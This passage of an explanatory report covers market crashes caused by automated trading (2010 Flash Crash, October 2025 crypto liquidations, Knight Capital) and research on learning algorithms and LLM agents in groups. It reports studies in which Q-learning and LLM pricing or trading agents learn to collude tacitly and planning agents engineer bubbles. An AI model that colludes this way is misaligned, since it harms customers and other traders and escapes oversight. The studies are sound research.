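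The contracts sold were E-Minis, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies and were then worth a little over $50,000 each. News about Greece's debts had unsettled investors all day. According to the report's executive summary, waiting buy orders in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. in New York.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a standard selling algorithm whose only target was to make its sales equal 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The settings did not limit the price or how quickly the sale should finish. For a sale at least as large within the previous year, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms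 that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while also buying and selling heavily, and the futures price fell by about 3%. Other firms were buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares, which pushed down share prices too.

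The selling algorithm sped up as trading grew heavier, as if heavier trading meant the market could absorb more. This created a second feedback loop, in volume rather than price. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sold led other traders to make *h* further trades as they passed it along. Each sale would then add 1 + *h* trades to the volume, and the algorithm would add 9% of that to its own sales in the next minute. By the same arithmetic as for the leveraged fund, volume would grow without limit if 0.09 × (1 + *h*) were above 1, which means an *h* of a little more than 10. Nobody has measured *h*, but contracts did change hands quickly. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and increased their net holding by only about 200.

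By then buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in about fifteen seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Individual shares had a second crisis at about the same time. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving too far, and their staff had to decide whether to keep trading. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. With real buyers and sellers gone, orders to trade at any price were matched with placeholder quotes as low as a penny and as high as $100,000. Market makers had posted these only because they were required to quote some price. CME Group,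 which owns the futures exchange, notes that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had started to rise. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

### Rival explanations of the 2010 crash

In the official account, the mutual fund's sale triggered the crash and the fast traders made it worse. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the fast traders' part in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-Mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classified accounts by their behaviour on the earlier days, then examined what the same accounts did during the crash.

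High-frequency traders behaved much as usual during the crash. The second-by-second relation between price changes and their holdings was statistically the same as on the days before. These traders tend to buy just before the price rises and sell just before it falls, often taking the last few contracts available at the old price. Slower market makers usually do the opposite and buy as prices fall, but their pattern changed during the crash. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by competing with other sellers for the few buyers left.

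Both parts of that conclusion can be true, because a rule that does little harm when there are many buyers can do a lot when there are few. A regulator who tested each fast trader's program on 5 May would have found the same pattern of behaviour that accompanied the crash on 6 May. This is good evidence that the crash arose from the combination of the programs and market conditions. The evidence is not entirely independent of the official account, because the CFTC and SEC drew partly on an early version of the same research.

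There is strong but incomplete evidence that the mutual fund's algorithm caused the crash. The earlier, slower sale suggests that speed mattered, although the market was also under more stress in May. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 in net sales by all sellers of its kind. It then sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising. The likely reason the first half of the sale was so much more destructive is a shortage of buyers, which ended when the price was low enough and traders had had a moment to look at it.

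Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of an E-Mini in line with the shares in the index by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down. A large seller in one market then had to rely on that market's buyers alone, which made selling extremely expensive. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) fit this explanation. At its low, the main fund tracking the S&P 500 was 10.1% below the previous day's close, compared with 9.2% for the E-Mini and 8.6% for the index itself. But the three lows may have come at slightly different moments, so these differences don't prove that arbitrage broke down.

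The official account also describes arbitrage carrying the fall from futures into shares, so this link may have worked until about 2:45 and then failed. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) found that the division of trading among many venues was important in explaining the most extreme price moves. This finding applies mainly to the shares and funds that traded at absurd prices, because E-Minis trade on a single exchange.

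In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders that one intends to cancel in order to create a false impression of supply or demand. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish that his orders caused the crash. Researchers who examined the whole order book at millisecond resolution thought it highly unlikely that they did.

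Even basic facts about the large sale are disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a claim by the data firm Nanex that the mutual fund's algorithm never placed an order for immediate execution and always waited for buyers to accept its offers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its sell orders were for immediate execution. More data can settle this disagreement, but it can't so easily show whether the crash would have happened without the sale. Transaction records contain what each firm did, but not what its program would have done at different prices, and only the firms had the programs.

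Before the crash, information was even more scattered. Some 250 firms traded E-Minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The exchange published only the orders near the current price, without names. The crash was therefore unforeseen for the ordinary reason that nobody knew all the positions and rules. It is unknown whether someone who did know them could have predicted the crash with a quick calculation, but nothing in the record suggests that they would have had to simulate every trade.

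In Kirilenko and colleagues' data, high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the mutual fund was selling 75,000. Anyone who knew both numbers could conclude that the price had to fall until other buyers came in, though not how far. The exchange could forecast the next few seconds more exactly because it held the pending stop orders. The software that stopped trading at 2:45:28 checks whether those orders would push the price more than a set distance, six index points for the E-Mini, and pauses the market before they do.

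### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges publish more of their rules than the firms of 2010 did. Much of their business is in perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no expiry date. A trader puts up collateral that may be only a small fraction of the bet. If losses use up too much of it, the exchange's software closes the bet, by selling if the trader bet on a rise. This is called liquidation, and it resembles the leveraged fund's rule except that the exchange enforces it.

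When too few traders want to buy, an insurance fund or similar reserve takes over the losing positions. If that isn't enough, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) dates the procedure to the exchange Huobi in 2015 and finds that virtually every centralised exchange uses the same formula, as does Hyperliquid, an exchange on a public blockchain.

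On 10 October 2025, news about American tariffs set off the largest single-day liquidation on record in these markets. The record still stood in August 2026, when *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) analysed the event in detail. Hyperliquid's public records show each forced sale, so researchers can trace the loop as it ran.

Garcia Seuma dates the start of the crash to 20:50 UTC. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling that followed came within thirty minutes. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange's software force-sold positions worth $641 million, of which only $64 million reached the order book, where it could push the price down directly. Nearly all the rest went to the exchange's reserve. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that auto-deleveraging closed a large number of accounts, wholly or partly, between 21:16 and 21:21, and that the day's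 total came to $2.05 billion. Chitra reports that other exchanges also ran through their insurance funds and began closing winning positions. This could create new sellers, because a trader who had bet on a fall to protect a holding of coins would suddenly lose that protection.

Garcia Seuma estimated the multiplier of the selling loop, which corresponds to *k*(*L* − 1) for the leveraged fund. In the first half hour, $644 million of forced sales reached the order book, and his figures imply that the price fell by about 11%. He estimated that each $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%. Forced sales would then account for about 2.1 percentage points of the fall, or a fifth of it, which makes the multiplier about 0.2. This is far below 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself. On this reading, the crash came mostly from a large outside shock that hit many indebted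 traders at once, and the chain reaction added little.

The estimate depends on a surprisingly low *k*, the price drop per dollar of forced sales. The same method gives a *k* three times as high for the calm day before, when each $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 1%. With that value, the multiplier would have been about 0.6. Large sales usually move prices less per dollar than small ones, but during the crash the price impact quoted on Hyperliquid for six major coins averaged between three and nine times its normal level, which suggests the market was absorbing sales worse than usual.

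A second estimate divides the $733 million sold over roughly the first fifteen hours by the $644 million sold in the first half hour. The ratio is 1.14, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.12. This calculation treats the whole first half hour as the initial shock, so if one liquidation can trigger the next within seconds, it would count most of any chain reaction as part of the shock. A third estimate, based on the timing of forced sales, also stays below 1 during the crash, though Garcia Seuma doesn't trust its absolute level.

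All three estimates cover only one exchange, Hyperliquid. The same coins trade on many others, and a forced sale on Binance lowers the price that Hyperliquid's software uses to determine which traders to liquidate. Garcia Seuma accepts that a loop running through several exchanges could be stronger than the part inside Hyperliquid. He also argues that the reserve weakened the loop by keeping positions off the order book at the worst moment. He predicts higher multipliers on exchanges without such a reserve, but nobody has yet tested this.

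Binance's rules also contributed. The exchange valued some of the coins that traders used as collateral at prices from its own market, so when those prices fell, the traders' accounts appeared to be worth less and more of them dropped below the limit. Binance later reimbursed customers $283 million.

The simple loop also predicted crash severity poorly. If the loop determined severity, an initial shock should grow more when the multiplier is higher beforehand. Garcia Seuma tested this on 157 observations from Binance. The theory requires a slope of exactly 1 between two measures of growth, but the estimated slope was −0.24, with a range of −0.77 to 0.28, so there was no sign of the predicted effect. Neither the amount of borrowing nor how badly the market was absorbing trades predicted severity.

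That failure of summary numbers doesn't make the crash irreducible. Two markets can have the same total borrowing while one has its liquidation prices spread evenly and the other has them bunched just below the current price. The stop-order example shows how much that difference can matter. On Hyperliquid every open position is public, so in principle anyone could have listed the price at which each would be liquidated and worked down the list. Garcia Seuma names this distribution of liquidation prices as the one promising predictor he couldn't test.

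The map would have shown only roughly how much forced selling a given price fall, such as 10%, would cause on Hyperliquid, because traders can add collateral or close their positions as the price moves. It would not have shown when the tariff news would arrive or what positions traders held elsewhere. Most exchanges did not make positions public in October 2025, although the rules were largely public. Garcia Seuma's companion paper *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing its record of individual liquidations, so outsiders can't reconstruct them minute by minute even afterwards.

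### Knight Capital, where one program was enough

Automated trading can also go badly wrong without any collective effect. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 SEC order, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight order-routing servers when installing new software. The software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using years before but had not deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on Power Peg.

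Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the total. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled, so the old function no longer stopped. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

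Other traders' programs affected how far prices moved and how much money Knight lost. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the eighth server's failure to stop sending orders did not depend on other traders. An engineer could have reproduced it on that server alone, using a simulated market that filled every order.

The selling algorithm of 2010 would have passed the same kind of test. It would have sold a steady 9% of the volume in a recording of an ordinary day's trading, as instructed, because recorded traders don't react to its sales. To find the problem, the engineer would have needed to simulate a market in which traders passed contracts on faster as more arrived and withdrew when the price fell too far. The trading rules needed to build that simulation belonged to other firms.

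## What happens when the traders and price-setters are learning algorithms?

The selling algorithm of 2010 followed the same rule however the market responded. A learning algorithm changes its behaviour in response to results, so even an owner who has read all of its code may not know how it will behave after training. Economists have studied groups of learning algorithms mostly in simulations, first with Q-learning programs and more recently with agents built on large language models (LLM agents).

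### Learning not to undercut a rival

A Q-learning program that keeps one estimate per action can't respond to what a rival has just done. A fuller version keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation, and the estimates include future rewards. After each move, the program updates the estimate for that move:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × best estimate in the next situation).

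Here α is the learning rate, and ρ is the value today of one unit of reward received next round.

Suppose two shops each choose a high or low price every day and can see yesterday's prices. Each earns 10 if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If only one shop prices low, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Let α be 0.1 and ρ be 0.95. After a day of high prices, one shop's estimate for pricing high again is 180, which is higher than its estimate for pricing low. Both shops price high, so this shop earns 10 and faces the same situation the next day. The sum in brackets is 10 + 0.95 × 180 = 181, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 180.1. If both prices stay high forever, the estimate climbs towards 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200.

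Whether prices stay high depends on what follows a price cut. If both shops price low for one day after the cut and then return to high prices, undercutting is worth 14 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 200 = 200.2, slightly more than the 200 from never undercutting. If they price low for two days, undercutting is worth only 196.6. This deters a shop from undercutting only if its program has learned what follows a price cut. The code contains no rule for punishing price cuts, so the threat exists only in the numbers that the two programs have learned.

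In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning programs in a standard model of repeated price competition. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished each price cut for a limited period, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

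Field evidence is scarcer. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. They could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software, but not if only one had. This is consistent with the programs having learned not to undercut each other, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not observe the programs' rules.

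### Two kinds of collusion among speculators

Collusion between speculators in a financial market can instead mean buying less of an asset they know is underpriced. Their buying raises the price, which reduces the profit on each unit. Suppose the asset is worth *d* more than its usual price and each unit bought raises the price by 1. Two competing speculators each buy *d*/3, so the price rises by 2*d*/3 and each earns *d*²/9. In a cartel, each would buy only *d*/4 and earn *d*²/8, which is 12.5% more.

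In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning programs as the speculators in a simulated market. The market also contained traders who placed random orders, investors who ignored information about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price. When there was little random trading, the programs' profits averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Even a perfect cartel would earn slightly more than competing speculators in this market, so the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level.

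To find out how the programs kept this up, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected order after training had finished. A tiny disturbance had no effect on the programs' trading. After a larger one, whatever its size, the programs traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced everyone's profits. They had learned to respond to a large enough price movement as if another program had stopped cooperating, although they stored only the previous period's price and value.

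When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can't tell from the price whether a rival has traded too much, so this kind of punishment can't work. The programs still earned more than competitive profits because of a bias in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading has more variable results than cautious trading. If a program trades aggressively and random orders cause a large loss, it lowers its estimate of what aggressive trading earns and stops trying it, so the estimate stays too low. If random orders bring a large gain instead, the program keeps trading aggressively until its estimate falls back to the true average. Over time, the programs give up aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, and all end up trading about as cautiously as members of a cartel.

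A common objection to the collusion results is that high profits may only show that the programs stopped exploring too early. That is roughly what happened in noisy markets. The objection is weaker in quiet markets, where the programs had tried each order size about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone. Dou and colleagues also found that after training in quiet markets, no program could have earned more by slightly changing its strategy. The cause of the high profits makes little difference to other traders, because in both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices contain less information.

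The slowness of learning is harder to dismiss. The simulations took between about 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. At one period per second during American trading hours, that is between three and a half years and more than 8,000 years. At one per millisecond, it ranges from less than a day to eight and a half years. The simulations also kept the market's basic conditions fixed throughout. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones might respond differently.

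### Planning a bubble

The speculators above learn from past results but don't work out how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations with programs that do this planning. The simulated market includes trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every mispricing.

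Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The speculators might together buy until the price reaches 115, let the trend-followers push it to 120, and sell to them before it falls back. This is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish whoever failed to help create it. In Dou's simulations, the programs learned rules that combined price triggers and overcame both problems without communication. When trend-following was strong, they ended up creating bubbles and profiting from them.

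Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that simpler Q-learners in the same setting did not trade this way. A program that is better at planning can therefore make the market less stable, even with the same information and goal. The danger depends on how much money follows trends and how much the arbitrageurs can trade against it, so planning programs would not necessarily create bubbles in every market.

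A trading program's effect on a market can depend on its training history as well as its design. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, trained trading programs in a simulated stock market. Programs that had not been exposed to a bubble followed short-term price movements and made later bubbles bigger. Programs that had been exposed to one traded on the stock's underlying value, which tended to shrink bubbles and sometimes prevented them. Both groups used the same learning method, so an auditor could not have predicted a program's effect from its code alone.

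### Thirty investors and one fund

The most direct comparison of Q-learners with LLM agents is a European Central Bank working paper from 2026. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, each holding one share. Twenty never act. The other 30 choose whether to redeem their share now for a payment of 1 or stay until the fund's investment matures. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so redemptions leave less for everyone who stays. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

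2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy.

Redeeming pays 1. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, so everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5. If all 29 other active investors redeem, staying pays about 1.31θ, so everyone should stay when θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). Between those values, the best choice depends on what the other investors do. At θ = 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else redeems and 0.72 if everybody else does. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs.

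In some treatments of the experiment, the fund could default, so the investment paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as without default, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour. In other treatments, investors didn't know θ, and each received a private signal equal to θ plus a random error of up to 0.01 or 0.05.

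The Q-learners played 500,000 rounds in each of 25 training runs. They used the simpler update, which gives no weight to future rounds. The LLM agents were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. Each received the rules as text in a separate query and made one decision, with the model's randomness set to zero. Anand and colleagues ran these queries three times.

They also tested each type with only one active investor, without default risk or private signals. Both types switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, as they should. This test alone would not have shown how differently groups of 30 behave.

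| Treatment | 30 Q-learners | 30 LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below a θ of about 0.56, none above | All redeem when θ is low, none when it is high, some in between |
| θ known, default risk | The switch from all to none moves to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Signal errors up to 0.01, no default risk | Sharp switch close to the theoretical cutoff | Sharp switch close to the theoretical cutoff |
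| Signal errors up to 0.05, no default risk | More redemptions than the theory predicts | Close to the theory |

The Q-learners switch at 0.56 because of what they learn early in training. Nearly every choice is random then, so each program first learns what staying pays on average when each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay. That average is more than 1 if θ is above 0.558, so above that value the programs begin to stay once they explore less. Each one that stays makes staying more profitable for the rest, and soon they all stay. Below 0.558, the same process leads them all to redeem.

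### The hot stove effect

With default risk, the Q-learners redeem even when staying would be better whatever the others did. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that after sitting on a hot stove lid, a cat won't sit on a cold one either. The same bias made Dou and colleagues' speculators too cautious.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everybody stays. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the other, an average of 1.6. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default reduces a program's estimate for staying by a tenth. From 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but if all 25 tested values of θ come up equally often, each program trains on 0.8 about 20,000 times.

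Once the estimate is below 1, the program redeems and learns nothing about staying. Only a random choice to stay can correct an estimate that is too low, and the chance of a random choice in any round falls from nearly 100% at the start of training to under 1% at the end.

A single Q-learner would have this problem too, so testing one program with default risk might have revealed the bias. The other investors make the bias harder to undo. If they are still staying, one good result raises the program's estimate of the value of staying from 0.94 to 1.05, and the program goes back to staying. But a default hits everyone who stayed, so the others may have switched to redeeming at around the same time. Staying then pays at most 1.31, and a good result raises the estimate only to 0.98.

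Several variations support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, the programs switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower, below the point where staying is always best. When all the investors were active and the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone who redeemed, they switched at a higher θ, about 0.95. At θ = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay, then drifted back to redeeming unless they learned very slowly. The measured redemption rate therefore depends partly on when training stops. Anand and colleagues conclude that with long enough training, everyone staying would be stable only at θ = 1, where the fund never defaults.

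The speculators gained from excessive caution because it kept them from competing away their profits. It hurt the fund investors because each redemption reduced what was left in the fund. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes these as "win-win" and "lose-lose" coordination. Whether each program's bias helps or harms the group depends on the game.

### Identical prompts, different beliefs

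Default risk hardly affected the LLM agents, because they calculated the average payoff from the rules and had no bad experiences to learn from. They had difficulty with intermediate values of θ, where the best choice depends on what others do. At θ = 0.55, staying is better only if at most 13 of the other 29 active investors redeem, and the prompt contained no information about how many would.

The 30 agents had the same model and the same instructions, yet they reached different conclusions. Even with the randomness setting at zero, separate queries produce tiny numerical differences in the model's calculations. Anand and colleagues argue that these differences usually don't matter, but can switch the model from one line of reasoning to another when several are equally reasonable. Some agents stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others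 redeemed because they expected a rush to redeem, assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or chose the option with the best worst case. At higher values of θ, more agents expected the others to stay, so redemptions fell.

Anand and colleagues found these beliefs by analysing the reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. A separate language model read each agent's text and picked out the agent's decisive belief about other investors, the justification for it, and a passage as evidence. The model then sorted all 30 results into categories and traced how justifications led to beliefs and beliefs to decisions. The researchers thought this was more reliable than asking agents afterwards, because the agents might invent a reason.

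The categories come partly from the researchers, whose instructions listed standard ones and required exactly three or four kinds of justification. The neat grouping is therefore weak evidence that agents reason in only a few ways. The arithmetic in the texts is better evidence of how they reason. Anand and colleagues extracted each agent's figure for how many redemptions would make the two choices equally good, and the average matched the theory almost exactly at every intermediate value of θ. The agents understood the payoffs and disagreed only about what the others would do.

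Private signals removed most of this disagreement. An investor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether the others' signals are mostly higher or mostly lower, so every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. Averaging the payoff from staying over those 30 cases gives a single cutoff, a θ of about 0.57. In the case that Anand and colleagues analysed in detail, each of the 30 agents redeemed if its own signal was below some cutoff, and expected the others to follow the same kind of rule.

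Agents following the same rule can make different choices. With θ at 0.55 and signal errors of up to 0.05, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed. The theory predicts 21 or 22 redemptions on average, so it matched this result only loosely, though it matched closely across the full range of θ.

Anand and colleagues argue that the variety of beliefs among agents without signals shows strategic reasoning rather than recall of known solutions. But a model trained on several textbook approaches could also reproduce different ones on different occasions. With signals, many agents identified the problem as a "global game", the textbook name for this kind of model. The researchers also tested other wordings without signals. A version that told the fund's story without equations gave similar results, and one that didn't mention money or funds led to fewer redemptions. They did not test the story version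 with private signals, and they expect that beliefs would vary more if the agents weren't told how the signals worked. It is therefore unclear whether private information would coordinate LLM agents that had not been given a textbook description of it.

LLM agents can also coordinate through repeated play. Anand and colleagues cite experiments by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer in which LLM agents set prices over many rounds and learned to collude. The fund's agents had no previous rounds to learn from.

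### How much could have been predicted?

These experiments support the claim that the code of one component is a poor guide to how the whole group behaves. Nearly the same learning rule led speculators to collude and investors to start a damaging run on a fund. Agents that made the same choices when alone behaved differently in groups. Changing what investors knew, without changing the model, moved them from scattered beliefs to a shared rule.

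But several outcomes were regular enough to forecast. One formula puts the Q-learners' switch at θ = 0.558, without the 15 million simulated decisions in each training run. The simulations can't confirm the third decimal place, because the tested values of θ were 0.025 apart. Anand and colleagues offered the formula to explain results they had already seen, but earlier research had found that independent Q-learners tend towards this kind of equilibrium, so someone could have forecast the switch beforehand.

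Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each market. Nearly all ended in collusion, through punishment when there was little random trading and through learning bias when there was a lot. Their theory had already ruled out punishment in markets with a lot of random trading. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models a Q-learning trader among rational investors. The trader's demand depended on past returns and affected future ones. This feedback made volatility change over time, but it also made returns partly predictable.

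This counts against calling these populations computationally irreducible, at least if the question is whether investors run or traders collude. The evidence is stronger for the fund's switching point, which a formula gives without simulation, than for results that merely repeat. When results repeat, earlier runs can be used to forecast the next one, but a new market may need new simulations. Dou and colleagues note that most researchers consider it intractable to analyse Q-learners mathematically, in general, in repeated games like theirs. Some outcomes also failed to repeat well, as redemptions with default risk varied considerably between training runs at certain intermediate values of θ.

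### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. Even so, the simulated market may differ from the real one. The results changed with the amount of random trading, the loss in a default, the learning rate and the wording of a prompt, all of which the researchers chose.

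The fund experiment is especially far from real conditions, since its 500,000 rounds would take nearly 2,000 years at one decision per trading day. An investment firm would have to train such a program on simulated or historical data, and investors in historical data don't react to the program's redemptions. The hot stove effect is probably more general than the exact redemption rates, because it requires only rare bad results and too little exploration afterwards.

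The simulated populations were also unusually uniform. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings. They say this uniformity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. Real programs may be similar too if firms build on the same underlying models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market design that copes with random traders may fail when traders make the same errors. Dou and colleagues also suggest that no firm would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would disappear. This seems doubtful, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, and the same temptation makes ordinary cartels unstable.

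Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups of Q-learners and LLM agents to future research. Real markets also contain people, and Goldstein suggests, based on early theoretical work, that people may keep an advantage over algorithms in many cases. He also points out that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Without that data, researchers can measure unusual profits or redemptions in a real market but can't easily tell whether learning algorithms caused them.

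## What do groups of language-model agents do that a single agent does not?

The LLM investors in the fund experiment each made one decision without hearing from the others. When LLM agents interact repeatedly, each responds partly to the others' choices, and the group can acquire preferences that its members didn't show at the start. Tests of one agent or a pair could have predicted some of these group effects, but researchers found others only by running the whole group.

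### The naming game

In the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word for something, players meet in random pairs and try to say the same thing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play it with letters of the alphabet in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two agents each pick a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains the choices and scores from its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a population, and agents get no reward for agreement across the group.

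In groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, every agent ended up using the same letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, where a round is as many pairings as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. Several letters were about equally common at first, then one became more common and spread to the whole group.

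A mathematical model from 2006 could have been used to predict that the agents would form a convention, without testing any LLM. In the model, each agent keeps a list of words, and one agent says a word from its list to another. If the second agent knows the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the second agent adds it to its list. The LLM agents' success rate rose much as it does in this model. But the model treats all words alike, so it predicts that each of the ten letters would win equally often, whereas the LLM groups clearly favoured some letters.

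In some cases, a single agent's first choice was enough to predict which option the group would settle on. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, the letter an agent with an empty memory nearly always picked.

### A bias that the first choice doesn't reveal

When the only options were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 tests, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of 24 such agents settled on M.

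Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the agents' third choice. After one interaction, an agent almost always keeps its letter if it matched its partner's and switches to its partner's letter if it didn't. Averaged over the four possible first interactions, it picks M 48.7% of the time, so it still has no clear preference. An agent that has failed twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, picks Q, its partner's latest letter, 45% of the time. An agent that has failed first with M against Q and then with Q against M picks M, its partner's latest letter, 85% of the time. Across the eight most likely memories, the average probability of picking M is 56%. As agents play M more often, other agents succeed with M more often and keep it.

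A tester who stopped after the second choice would have leaned slightly towards Q, the wrong letter. But a tester who tried every possible memory on one agent would have had enough information to predict the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up by largely the same researchers. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the probability of each word for every memory, then simulated groups by drawing choices from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of real LLM agents.

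The collective bias therefore doesn't show in one agent's first choice, but it does show in a full record of how one agent responds to each possible memory. Such a record is feasible only when agents have very few possible messages to exchange. With ten letters instead of two, there are more than ten billion possible memories. Agents that exchange ordinary sentences have far too many possible histories to test, but running the group at least shows which ones occur.

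The bias also varies in strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J picked F in 24 of 40 runs, which is even closer to chance.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues used their stored probabilities to study eleven pairs of words, including socially sensitive ones such as "his" and "her", with four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models began with nearly the same preferences.

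Larger groups were easier to predict. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the group grew. A word that gets ahead by luck in the first few pairings can take over a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and the outcome depends on small imbalances in how agents respond to their memories. An equation for the share of agents with each memory then predicts which word wins.

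The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so testing only pairs of agents can mislead. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight", and only groups of at least six switched to favouring "gay". Large Llama groups often never agreed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

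### Overturning a convention

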